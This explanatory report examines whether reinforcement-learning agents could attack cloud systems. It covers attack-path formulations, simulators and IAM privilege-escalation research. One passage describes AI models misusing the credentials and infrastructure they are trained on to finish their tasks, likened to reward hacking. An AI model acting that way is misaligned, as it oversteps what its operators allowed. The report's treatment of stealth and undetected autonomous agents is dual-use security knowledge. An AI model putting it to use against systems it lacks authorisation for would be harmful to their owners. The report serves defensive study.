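# Reinforcement learning as a means of attacking cloud systems

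## What is the threat, and which basic ideas does it rest on?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error, making actions that lead to more reward more likely. It is best known from games such as Go, where programs have reached champion level through repeated play. Breaking into a computer system is somewhat similar, because the attacker starts with little access, tries one step after another, learns what each step opens up, and reaches the goal only at the end. Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to choose the steps of an intrusion, at first in small simulated computer networks. Much of what an attacker might want is now in rented "cloud" systems. This report examines the claim that a neural network trained by RL could find its way through such a system faster, or more cheaply, than a human attacker.

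### Learning by trial and reward

In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (RL), Sutton and Barto (2018) define RL as learning which action to take in each situation so as to maximise a numerical reward. The learner, called the *agent*, isn't told the right action and has to find it by trying. A later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defines the agent's *environment* as everything outside the agent. For an attacker, this includes the machines, the firewalls and the people defending them.

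Training runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as a list of the machines that answer on a network, and picks an action, such as scanning one of them. The environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's *policy*, the learned rule that chooses the next action based on what the agent has observed. An *episode* is one run from first access to success or failure, and training consists of many episodes.

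Learning is difficult because reward often comes late. Suppose a scan loses one point, a stolen password earns nothing, and the database at the end earns a hundred. An agent that considered only immediate reward would never scan anything. Most of the methods in Sutton and Barto's textbook therefore estimate a *value* for each situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Once a few lucky episodes have reached the database, the estimate for holding the password goes up, and then so does the estimate for the scan that led to it. The agent must repeat what has worked to earn reward, but it must also try new actions to find anything better. The textbook calls this conflict the exploration–exploitation dilemma. A failed attempt in a simulator uses only a moment of computing time, but on a live system it may set off an alarm.

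The simplest policy is a lookup table that lists the best known action for each situation. That works for noughts and crosses, but not for attacking a network. Even a modest network of 20 machines with five services each has 100 services, and the attacker may know each one to be running, know it to be absent, or not have checked. That gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, situations, without counting passwords and permissions. No computer can store such a table, and no agent could visit every situation even once. A deep neural network, which is a mathematical function with many layers of adjustable numbers, therefore replaces the table. It turns an observation into a score for each possible action. Because similar observations tend to produce similar scores, practice in one situation can carry over to others that never came up in training, but this isn't guaranteed. An agent can also do well by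 memorising one fixed sequence of moves, a danger that Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes for agents that train on a network that never changes.

The same article gives two reasons why a computer network is harder than a game. A computer system accepts a vast range of commands, while a video game typically permits only a handful of actions at a time. The state of a network is also enormous and, unlike the pieces on a board, nobody can observe it reliably. Because an intruder has to work to find out where things are, researchers often model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the true state and must gather information.

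### The target and the intruder's steps

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute, describes the cloud as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can obtain and give back quickly and with little management effort. A company that uses Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud rents its computers instead of owning them. It often rents a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares one physical machine with several others. A *container* is a lighter package that holds a program and the files it needs. It is isolated from other containers but shares the core of the operating system with them. A large application may consist of hundreds of containers, so its owners leave managing them to an *orchestrator*. The most widely used is Kubernetes, which assigns each container to a machine, restarts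 those that fail and adds more when traffic grows.

The *control plane* sits above all this. It consists of the interfaces through which customers and their programs create cloud resources, change them and give them permissions. In a company's own server room, somebody has to install a new machine by hand, but in a cloud a single authorised request can create a machine, copy its disk or delete it. It therefore matters a great deal who may send which request. The *identity and access management* (IAM) service controls this, and it gives accounts to programs and machines as well as to people.

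A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do what the owner did not intend. It is called a *zero-day* when no fix is available, and an *n-day* when it is already public or fixed but not yet patched everywhere. An *exploit* is the program or data that takes advantage of a flaw. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves an identity. An attacker who holds a valid one may not need an exploit, because the system treats the intruder as an authorised user. *Privilege escalation* means gaining permissions that the attacker's account was not meant to have. *Lateral movement* means going from one compromised machine or account to another.

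An *attack path* joins such steps into a route from first access to a target. For example, a flaw in a web page might give an intruder control of a container that holds a credential for its own account. If that account has the right to change permissions, the intruder can use it to reach the customer database. An administrator who checked each of these settings separately might approve them all. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in cloud services generally. When services from different providers authorise one another, they create paths to higher privileges that exist only at the level of the whole system. Attack paths make the claim about RL plausible because RL is designed for problems that require finding a good sequence of steps among very many.

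Most of the research is presented as *penetration testing*, an authorised simulated attack to find weaknesses. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes this as a cycle in which the tester gathers information, uses a vulnerability to get in, and repeats the process from the new position until they reach the target. An intruder follows the same cycle, but without permission or a final report to the client.

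The work is being automated because skilled people are expensive. Schwartz cites a 2015 estimate by the network company Cisco of more than one million unfilled security jobs worldwide, and *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the professional body ISC2 of a shortfall of 4.8 million. Both estimates concern defenders and come from organisations with an interest in the matter. But skilled attackers are expensive for the same reasons as skilled testers, and a tool that makes the skill cheaper for one side is likely to do the same for the other.

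### Three meanings of the threat

People who warn about RL as a means of attack may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The oldest form of the threat is the *attack policy*, a small neural network trained by RL to choose steps in an intrusion from a fixed list of actions. Its input is a row of numbers that encode what the attacker has found so far, and its output is a choice such as "scan machine 7", which ordinary software carries out. It doesn't read text or write code. All of its skill comes from its training episodes, so RL accounts for all of its successes. However, it cannot take a step that its designers left off the list.

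A *language-model agent* is a large language model that acts by calling tools, running code and reading the results in a loop. A *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The model first learns from a very large body of text, including security manuals. Its developers may then train it further using RL with a *verifiable reward*, which is a reward given by an automatic check. "Capture the flag" security contests suit this well because the player must recover a secret string from a prepared system, and a computer can check the string instantly. *Pentest-R1* (2025) applies this method to penetration testing. It uses RL to train a model first on experts' written walkthroughs of practice targets, then in an interactive environment where the model runs commands and has to recover from its own errors.

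When a language-model agent breaks into a system, its success may be due to what the model learned from text, what RL added or what the harness supplied, and an account of the break-in alone seldom shows which. The usual division of the field does not help separate these causes. *APT-Agent* (2026), for example, divides automated penetration testing into an RL branch and a language-model branch, which fits earlier work but puts a language model trained by RL in both.

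The third meaning concerns models that misuse the infrastructure they are trained or tested on, without anyone having asked for an attack. Such a model runs on cloud machines and has access to some credentials and connections, which it may use in ways its operators did not intend because this helps it finish its task. This is close to *reward hacking*, earning the reward by a route the designers did not intend. RL is a possible cause of the behaviour here, whereas an attacker who trains a policy uses RL as a tool. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has made this a practical concern.

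Attacks on RL systems are a different problem from attacks that use RL, though the two share a vocabulary and search results mix them. In an attack on an RL system, someone tampers with a policy's observations, or with its rewards during training, so that it makes bad decisions. This is a concern for a cloud provider that uses a trained policy to distribute work among its servers, but it has little to do with whether RL can produce a capable intruder.

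### From planners to language-model agents

Computers were searching for attack paths long before anyone applied RL to the task. From the late 1990s, researchers built *attack graphs*, in which each point is a state of the system and each line is a known exploit that leads from one state to the next. Hoffmann's *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015) credits *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) with bringing the problem into AI planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The 2005 paper modelled an office with a document server, a careless colleague and a malicious insider named Bob. Each of the model's 56 actions had preconditions and effects, and the planner combined actions into a sequence that ended with Bob reading the secret document. The analyst could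 also ask for a plan that kept Bob's risk of detection below a set level. By 2010, the company Core Security was using AI planning in a commercial penetration-testing tool.

Planners of this type need full knowledge of the network. Hoffmann notes that the Core Security model assumes the attacker knows how all the machines connect and how each is configured, which no outsider does. In 2012, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann's *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* treated the task as planning under incomplete knowledge, in which the attacker starts with probabilities about each machine and refines them by scanning. This was closer to real intrusions but required so much computation that they had to solve the problem one machine at a time.

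Schwartz turned to RL because of a different gap in the planners' knowledge. Planners don't know what each exploit will do unless somebody writes it down and keeps the list current while software and exploits change every week. An RL agent doesn't need this list because it learns the outcomes by trying exploits. Schwartz built a simulator of networks under attack and trained agents in it, some with a lookup table and some with a neural network. Microsoft followed in April 2021 with CyberBattleSim, a free simulator of what happens after a break-in. The agent starts with one infected machine and a partial view of the network. It can attack that machine locally, attack another remotely, or connect to another with credentials it has found. Its reward is higher for taking over a database server than a test machine. CyberBattleSim represents each vulnerability as a condition, a probability of success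 and an outcome, such as a leaked credential, and runs no real exploits.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not require its user to list the outcomes of exploits, but it needs more practice than is feasible on a live network. The practice therefore takes place in a simulator, and someone has to write the outcomes into it, which weakens the case for RL. How much this matters depends on the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator is used on a real system. Simulator research has continued despite this weakness. *NASimJax* (2026) runs the training on graphics processors for speed, and its formal model draws a new scenario for every episode, so a policy gains less from memorising a single network.

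Meanwhile, most of the attention has gone to language models. He and colleagues collected 81 papers on the subject, of which two date from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026, and divide the period into four phases. In 2023 a system such as PentestGPT could propose the next step, but a person had to type in each command and copy the output back. Agents with direct access to tools no longer needed a person to do this, but on long tasks the accumulated record of earlier steps degraded their reasoning. From 2024 developers split the work among teams of agents, with one to plan, one to scout and one to exploit. These teams still drew on human demonstrations and so, according to the survey, on techniques that human testers already knew. The fourth phase, which began in 2025, uses RL with verifiable rewards. The obstacle He and colleagues name for it is common in training attack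 policies. Successful sequences are rare, so the agent needs many episodes, and resetting the target after each one takes substantial resources.

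## How can an intrusion be written as a reinforcement learning problem?

Before an agent can learn to break into a network, someone must define the intrusion as a decision problem. This is usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount on later rewards. Designers have a lot of freedom in defining each part, and their choices largely determine how hard the problem is and what kind of attacker the training produces.

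### The five parts

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In Schwartz's simulator, it records whether the attacker controls each machine, whether the attacker can reach it, and whether each service on it is present, absent or unknown. "Markov" means that what happens next can depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters. For example, if an alarm goes off at the third failed login, the state must include the number of failed logins. Otherwise, the agent can't tell whether another failure will set off the alarm.

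*DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which each machine has a detection level that represents the defenders' suspicion and builds up over time. An alert leads the defenders to isolate the machine, patch it or monitor it more heavily. The agent can read both the detection level and the alert threshold. Hassan and colleagues argue that it could not otherwise learn stealth, because nothing it observed would explain the penalties. An authorised tester may well get these readings, but a policy trained this way relies on information that a real intruder would normally lack.

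The *actions* are the scans, exploits and privilege escalations on the agent's list. In *NASimJax* each one targets a particular machine, and their number is

machines × (scan types + operating systems × (vulnerable services + vulnerable processes)).

With 40 machines, four scan types, two operating systems, five vulnerable services and five vulnerable processes, the agent has 40 × (4 + 2 × 10) = 960 possible actions, compared with the few dozen legal moves a chess player usually has.

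The *transition function* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A simulator needs values for these probabilities, and good ones are hard to find. *Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (Cody, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) derives them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for rating the severity of flaws. An exploit succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 depending on whether the attack's complexity is rated low, medium or high. These three numbers are not based on counts of how often exploits work. Cody and colleagues warn that severity is not the same as risk, and that the scores do not carry over to a whole attack path.

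The *reward* defines the agent's goal. Schwartz uses the value of any newly compromised machine minus a penalty for the action. Cody and colleagues, who study how an intruder gets stolen data out of a network, give 100 points for reaching an exit and subtract one for each step. They also subtract points for actions against services that defenders tend to watch: six for an exploit against an authentication service, four for one against a data service and two for one against any other service. The penalty for a scan is one point smaller in each case. The agent therefore learns to avoid well-guarded machines, although the state does not represent defenders. Cody and colleagues set the penalties by judgement and expect other organisations to choose a different scale.

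Finally, the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 100 that is 50 steps away counts for 7.7 now, while with γ = 0.99 it counts for 60.5. Hoffmann finds discounting unintuitive for intrusions because each one is comparatively short. Researchers often discount anyway because it makes the problem easier to compute. In one test in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013), the same two-machine problem took 18 seconds to solve with γ = 0.95 and 280 seconds with γ = 0.99.

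### Two routes to one target

A small example shows how these parts produce a decision. An attacker wants to reach one target, which gives a reward of 100. Each attempt at a step subtracts 1 from the total reward, detection ends the run with no further reward, and there is no discount (γ = 1). If an attempt fails without being detected, the attacker can try again.

One option is a direct step, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and alerts the defenders with probability 0.2. In the remaining half of cases nothing changes. If V is the value of this option, then

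V = −1 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × V,

which gives V = 29 / 0.5 = 58. An equation of this kind, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that may follow it, is called a *Bellman equation*.

The other option goes through an intermediate machine. Each of its two steps succeeds with probability 0.8 and alerts the defenders with probability 0.05; otherwise, with probability 0.15, the attacker tries again. Holding the intermediate machine has a value of (−1 + 0.8 × 100) / 0.85 = 92.9. The first step leads to that position rather than to the target, so its value is (−1 + 0.8 × 92.9) / 0.85 = 86.3. The best policy is to take this longer route.

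Now suppose the defenders watch the longer route more closely, so that each step succeeds with probability 0.6 and alerts them with probability 0.3. The same calculation gives 65.6 at the intermediate machine and 42.6 at the start, and the best policy switches to the direct step.

| Route | Success per attempt | Detection per attempt | Chance of reaching the target | Average number of attempts | Value |
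|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct step | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | 2.0 | 58.0 |
| Two steps, lightly watched | 0.8 | 0.05 | 89% | 2.3 | 86.3 |
| Two steps, closely watched | 0.6 | 0.3 | 44% | 1.9 | 42.6 |

Almost all of the difference between the two routes comes from detection, and very little from the penalty for attempts, so a policy that maximises this reward behaves stealthily even though the reward has no explicit term for stealth. Closer monitoring lowers the value of the longer route from 86.3 to 42.6 (last row), but an attacker who knows about the change can take the direct step instead, which is worth 58, and lose only 28.3. A policy trained before the change would keep to the longer route until somebody retrained it.

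### How the reward reaches the opening step

The calculation above used the probabilities, which an RL agent does not have. *Q-learning*, the algorithm that Schwartz tested, replaces them with experience. For each state s and action a it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action it corrects the estimate:

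Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available there. The bracketed term is the gap between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The *learning rate* α sets how much of that gap each update closes.

This example uses the two-step route with α = 0.1, all estimates starting at 0, and every attempt succeeding. In the first run, the opening step gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state whose actions are still estimated at 0, so the step's estimate becomes 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. The final step gives a reward of 100 − 1 = 99, so its estimate becomes 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. In the second run, the opening step leads to a state whose best action is now estimated at 9.9, so the step's estimate rises to −0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 + 9.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. After the third run, it is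 2.5.

After the first run, the opening step of the better route has a lower estimate than the untried direct step, which is still at 0. An agent that always picked the highest estimate would now switch to the direct step, so the algorithm has to choose some actions at random. If it tries every action often enough and the learning rate shrinks over time, the estimates approach their true values of 92.9 for the final step, 86.3 for the opening step and 72.1 for the direct step. The direct step's value is higher than 58 because Q is calculated for the best behaviour afterwards, which after one unnoticed failure means switching to the longer route.

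In this simple form of the algorithm, reward moves back one step per run, so on a six-step path the agent must succeed six times before its estimate for the first action improves. Most recent work on penetration testing uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and can pass reward back over several steps at once. PPO also learns little about the target until a run reaches it.

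### Why success is rare at the start

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If it has 20 actions to choose from and exactly one is right at each step, it makes six right choices in a row once in 20⁶ = 64 million tries on average. With the 960 actions of the network above, it does so once in about 8 × 10¹⁷ tries.

Most of those 64 million tries end at the first wrong choice, so they amount to some 67 million actions. Schwartz's simulator ran between 17,000 and 126,000 actions a second, depending on network size, so it would finish them in nine minutes to a little over an hour. Between two virtual machines, Schwartz measured about four scans a second. At that rate, the same actions would take more than six months, not counting the time to reset the machines.

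These figures apply only if a single mistake ends the run or undoes the progress. Many simulators just deduct a point for a wrong choice and let the attacker keep all access gained so far. An agent choosing at random among 20 actions then needs 20 tries per step on average, or 120 for the whole path. The same network can therefore be trivial or practically impossible to learn, depending on how the simulator handles mistakes, and a realistic defence brings it closer to impossible. According to Hassan and colleagues, an untrained policy that faces all defences from the first episode collects heavy penalties before it reaches anything valuable, and learns to end the episode early instead of exploring. They therefore switch the defences off for the first 30% of training, run them weakly for the next 30%, and raise the difficulty for the remainder.

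Another remedy is to reward intermediate steps. *NASimJax* gives a bonus for each machine that a scan discovers, and it also hides actions that cannot work, such as an exploit for the wrong operating system. Such bonuses give the agent its first reward sooner, but they also change its objective. If the bonus for discovering machines is too large, the best policy may be to map the network and never break into anything. *SoK*, a review of deep RL in computer security (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar example from defence, in which a badly chosen reward leads to a policy that protects a network by locking every account.

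### What the attacker cannot see

The two-route example treats a failed attempt as bad luck, so the attacker can repeat an exploit until it works. Hoffmann objects to modelling exploits this way. An exploit usually fails because the target does not have the flaw, and it will fail again the next time. The assumption has a large effect on the numbers. If the attacker has to commit to one route and can try each step only once, the direct step is worth 29, while the longer route is worth 62.2 under light watching and 34.4 under close watching. The longer route is better in both cases, so the best policy no longer switches to the direct step when watching increases.

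Sarraute and colleagues therefore place the uncertainty somewhere else. In their model the outcome of an exploit follows with certainty from the target's configuration, and what the attacker doesn't know is the configuration. This makes the task a POMDP. The attacker holds a *belief*, which is a probability b(s) for each state the system might be in, and revises it after taking action a and observing o:

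b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o if the true state is now s′. The sum is the probability of having arrived in s′, and the division makes the new beliefs add up to 1. In an example from Sarraute and colleagues, a machine has one of eight configurations, all equally likely at 1/8. If a scan finds a certain port open, two are ruled out and the other six rise to 1/6 each. If the port is closed, only two remain, at 1/2 each. The attacker also learns from the failure of an exploit that works on just one configuration, because the other seven rise to 1/7 each.

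The attacker can now weigh the benefit of a scan against the time it takes. Earlier tools scanned everything first and attacked afterwards. In one example from the 2013 paper, the computed policy checks a single port and then immediately tries the exploit for the most common operating system, because identifying the machine's system would take more time than the information is worth. An MDP with fixed success probabilities cannot produce this behaviour, since nothing the attacker learns about a machine changes an exploit's chance of success.

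The drawback of this model is that its number of states roughly triples with each additional machine. At eight machines, the solver ran out of memory before it had finished reading the problem. The computer had only 3 GB of memory, and a modern one could handle more machines, but exponential growth would soon exhaust its memory too. RL avoids the explicit belief by giving a neural network either a record of past observations along with the current one or a memory of its own. The network then has to learn from experience what the past observations imply.

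*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) found that most earlier work on trained attackers let the agent see the full state of the network, although a real intruder sees only part of it. McFadden and colleagues found the same assumption elsewhere in security. Of the 66 papers they reviewed, only six of which were on penetration testing, 20 clearly treated a partly hidden problem as fully visible, and another 20 did so to a lesser degree. In 39 of the 66, at least one part of the decision process was unclear, and a high success rate is hard to interpret if the unclear part is what the agent could see.

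Even the POMDP is an incomplete model, as the question mark in the 2013 paper's title suggests. It does not account for changes in typical configurations as people update their software, or for an administrator who responds to the attack, which turns the decision problem into a game between two players.

### When a planner is enough

The older methods, attack graphs and classical planning, need full knowledge of the network but no training. Classical planning also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain, as *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) notes.

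Hoffmann shows that if each exploit takes the attacker from one machine to the next and there is a single target, the best attack is the shortest path through the network, which can be found the way a route planner finds one for roads. Core Security (2010) reported that its planner needed 5.5 seconds for a network of 200 machines with 1,600 possible actions and 100 goals. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* that classical planning algorithms are guaranteed to find a valid sequence of actions if one exists. RL has no such guarantee in practice, and may need millions of attempts to find a sequence that a planner can calculate.

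Uncertain outcomes alone do not change this. In the two-route example, a few lines of arithmetic on known probabilities gave the values of 58 and 86.3 without any training. An agent that trains on a complete attack graph with known probabilities, as in the work of Cody and colleagues, likewise learns something a program could in principle compute directly.

The case for RL has to rest on another argument, and there are two candidates. The first is Schwartz's argument that the outcomes of exploits are unknown, which is much weaker when the agent trains in a simulator. Even on a real system, unknown outcomes don't necessarily call for RL. Wang and colleagues built CheckMate, which uses a planner that does not learn from reward. A language model carries out each step and reports what happened, and the planner then updates its picture of the target and chooses the next step. In tests on deliberately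 vulnerable software, CheckMate raised the success rate by over 20% and cut time and cost by more than half compared with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, a language-model agent from late 2025 that did its own planning.

The other, better candidate is reuse of a trained policy across networks. *NASimJax* trains a single policy to maximise its average return over a range of generated networks, without telling it which one it faces. Most of the computation happens once, during training. On a new network the policy needs little computation per step, and it has already learned from thousands of others when a scan is worthwhile. A planner that properly accounts for hidden information has to start afresh on each network and soon runs out of memory. The benefit of reuse depends on the new network resembling those in training, and on the policy outperforming simpler methods, such as a classical planner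 that replans after every scan.

Researchers do not always compare RL with such alternatives. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, eight gave neither a theoretical reason nor an experimental comparison to justify RL over traditional methods, and 17 gave only a theoretical reason. The choice of method also depends on who is searching, because the owner of a cloud account can list its machines and permissions and hand them to a planner, while an intruder has to discover them one request at a time.

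## What changes when the target is a cloud?

In a cloud, permissions largely determine where an intruder can go next, as cables and switches do in an office network. An attacker who controls one office machine can attack another only if the wiring and firewall rules connect the two, but the control plane of a public cloud usually accepts requests over the internet from anyone with a valid credential. An attacker who controls one cloud machine may therefore reach the data on another in one step, even with no network connection between them, if a program on the first has permission to copy the disk of the second.

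The simulators that researchers use to train attack policies mostly don't let an attacker change permissions. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes NASimEmu as consisting of network segments, machines, services and firewalls. In CyberBattleSim, an attacker uses stolen credentials to get into another machine, not to change permissions.

In 2019, an attacker exploited permissions to steal data from the American bank Capital One, exposing 100 million credit card applications and accounts. According to *Efficient IAM Greybox Penetration Testing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controlled a virtual machine that could act under one *role*, a bundle of permissions that a person or program can take on. From there the attacker reached a second role with access to the bank's stored data.

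### The permission flow graph

Hu and colleagues represent such a system as a *permission flow graph*. Its nodes are entities, such as users, groups, services and roles. Its edges are *flows*, along which one entity's permissions can pass to another, as a group's permissions pass to its members. A flow is open if the relationship currently exists and closed if it could exist but does not. If P(e) is the set of permissions that entity e holds, one pass over the graph replaces it with

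P′(e) = P(e) ∪ ⋃ P(e′), taken over every entity e′ with an open flow to e.

A program repeats these passes until nothing changes, a state called a *fixed point*. It must reach one because a pass can only add permissions, and the number of possible permissions is finite. The result shows what every entity can do under the current settings.

Privilege escalation also involves changing the graph itself, which some permissions allow. An attacker who can add a user to a group can open a closed flow, and one who can attach a new policy to a user can grant permissions directly. Hu and colleagues model a direct grant as a flow by adding an imaginary entity that already holds the permission, with a closed flow from it to the recipient. Every move the attacker can make then opens a flow. A configuration allows privilege escalation if the attacker's entity can use permissions it holds, one after another,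 to gain a target permission it lacked at the start.

For example, suppose an attacker controls a service that currently acts under role 1. Role 1's only permission lets its holder take on role 2. Role 2 can read the customer database, which is the target. The flow from role 1 to the service is open, but the flow from role 2 is closed.

| Moment | Permissions of the service | Flow from role 2 |
|---|---|---|
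| Settings as written | none of its own | closed |
| After the first pass | take on role 2 | closed |
| After the second pass | no change (fixed point) | closed |
| The service takes on role 2 | take on role 2 | open |
| After the next pass | take on role 2, read the database | open |

An administrator who checked the service's permissions at the first fixed point would not find the database among them. The escalation needs one more step, which is an authorised request. It exploits no software flaw apart from whatever gave the attacker control of the service.

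Someone with the complete graph can find these paths without any learning. A program passes over the graph repeatedly, opening every flow that the attacker's permissions allow, until a pass changes nothing. For 25 entities and 252 permissions, this takes at most 25 × 252 = 6,300 additions, which is trivial for a computer.

The shortcut works because permissions in this model only accumulate. By contrast, *CloudLens* (2024), which treats attacks on cloud permissions as a sequence of decisions, lets each identity take on only one role in a given plan, so choosing one role rules out the others. Finding an attack path in the *CloudLens* model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but a path through an ordinary company's configuration may be much easier to find.

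### A tester that learns which question to ask

Hu and colleagues use RL because they assume that the tester does not have the complete graph. A company that hires an outside firm to check its permissions may not want to hand over what amounts to a map of its organisation, and removing the sensitive parts by hand is laborious. Their tool, TAC, instead queries the customer about whether a specific entity has a specific permission, one such pair at a time. The customer can answer yes or no, or decline to answer, and limits the number of queries.

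This makes testing a decision process in which the state is the information TAC has so far, an action is a question, and each question reduces the reward by one point. An episode ends when TAC finds an escalation or uses up the budget. After a "yes", TAC marks the permission as held and repeats the passes over the graph. A "no" or a refusal leaves the graph unchanged. TAC can therefore prove that a path exists but not that there is none.

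The example above has three entities and two permissions, which makes six possible questions, but two are enough. TAC's first question might be whether the service can take on role 2. If the answer is yes, it makes sense to ask next whether role 2 can read the database, which would probably be a wasted question otherwise.

A *graph neural network* gives each unanswered question a probability of being asked next. It computes a row of numbers for each node from those of the node's neighbours, so the same network can process graphs of different sizes. Hu and colleagues trained it on 2,000 artificial misconfigurations for 20 episodes each. They generated these from 72 entity types and 219 flow templates, taken from Amazon's documentation and published work on privilege escalation. Because training on some tasks can harm performance on others, they trained a separate network for each type of entity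 that the attacker might control.

They then tested TAC on 500 new artificial cases, the 31 cases in the public collection IAM Vulnerable, and two real misconfigurations from a cloud security start-up. For comparison, they ran three existing tools with access to the complete configuration.

| Test set | Possible questions per case | Budget | Escalations TAC found | Found by existing tools with full access |
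|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 artificial cases | up to 8,448 | 100 | 362 | 370 to 440 |
| 31 public cases | up to 27 | 10 | 23 | 19 to 22 |
| 31 public cases | up to 27 | 20 | 31 | 19 to 22 |
| 2 real cases | about 1,300 and 6,300 | 60 | 2 | 0 |

(For the 23 of 31, the paper prints a miss rate of 3%, apparently a misprint, since 8 missed cases out of 31 are 26%.)

The perfect score on the public collection is less impressive than it looks, because 20 questions are most of the 27 possible in even the largest case. Hu and colleagues also ran four weaker versions of TAC, including one that picks its questions at random. Even the lowest scores among the four were 17 cases with 10 questions and 23 with 20.

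The artificial cases are a better test of RL. With a budget of 100, TAC found its 362 escalations with 19 questions on average. A version not trained beforehand on other cases found 175 and needed 1.8 times as many questions, and the random version found fewer than 34. This supports the argument that RL is worth the effort when a policy can be reused on new targets. The two real cases also support it, although two is a very small sample. Each contained a path of at least five steps, and all four weaker versions failed on both at every budget up to 100.

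TAC uses RL to ask a cooperative customer fewer questions. It never sends a request to the customer's cloud, so it is not an attack. Hu and colleagues simulated the customer with a program that declines some questions and answers the rest truthfully. An intruder has no such customer to question. The nearest equivalent is to send requests and see which ones the cloud refuses, but each refusal may leave a trace. An intruder could in principle train a similar network to choose those requests, but Hu and colleagues did not test this, and their reward of −1 per question does not account for the risk of detection.

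### What helps a search and what gets in its way

Clouds suit automated intruders in several ways. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a program can carry out every action in a cloud, and that clouds have built-in ways to list their resources and who may use them. Each provider also gives all its customers the same interfaces, so Hu and colleagues could build their training cases from public documentation. An attacker can rent the same services and practise on them, which is rarely possible with a company's own server room.

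Configurations are often copied as well. Many companies describe their cloud in code and create each copy of a system from it, so one mistake in the code appears in every copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works this way. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a search for flaws in a staging system, a full copy kept for testing. The findings applied equally to the system AISI's researchers use.

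A single credential can also grant far more access than its holder needs. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) highlights "dormant" permissions, which an account holds but does not use. The owner does not need them, but an intruder may be able to use them to advance an attack. The paper's method for removing these permissions significantly reduced their number in the clouds of eight medium-sized companies.

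Other features make the search harder. Cloud resources are often short-lived, so a machine that the intruder found an hour ago may no longer exist. The credentials of a role also typically expire. Providers limit how many requests an account can make in a given time, and an untrained agent needs too many attempts to learn within such limits, so the policy would have to be trained beforehand.

Clouds can also log every request to the control plane, which puts attackers who work by trial and error at a disadvantage, but only if something reacts to the logs. In AISI's test, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

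Finally, permissions can change during the search. Amazon, for example, attaches restrictive policies to exposed credentials, as Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Cloud Security Research* reported in September 2026. This can reduce an attacker's permissions, which a graph whose passes only add permissions does not represent. An RL agent could learn to allow for such changes if they occurred in training, but often they do not. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not effectively address changes in their task over time, and another 13 did so only partly.

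### Who has to close the path

Provider and customer divide the work of securing a cloud, an arrangement known as *shared responsibility*. Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes the underlying division of labour, in which customers specify what they want to run and providers implement and execute it. The provider therefore protects the buildings, the physical machines and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer is responsible for its data and the permissions it grants. Responsibility for the rest depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine normally has to update its operating system, but one who rents a ready-made database leaves that to the provider.

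The path in the example lies entirely on the customer's side. The provider's systems worked as designed when they let the service take on role 2, and the provider cannot easily tell whether the customer meant to allow it. Even the customer may not see a mistake. In June 2026 the security company Skyhawk reported that its AI attack tool had taken over an unnamed company's whole Amazon cloud organisation in seconds, starting from low-privilege access and using only correctly configured permissions. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) relays this account, which relies on the claims of a company that sells the tool. The mechanism is still plausible, because permissions that are each reasonable can combine to create an attack path.

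Customers must also follow the provider's rules when they test their own systems. Pentera (2025), another security company, warns that breaking these rules, even by accident, can lead to anything from slowed requests to a permanent ban. This makes reinforcement learning awkward to use, because it learns through large numbers of failed attempts.

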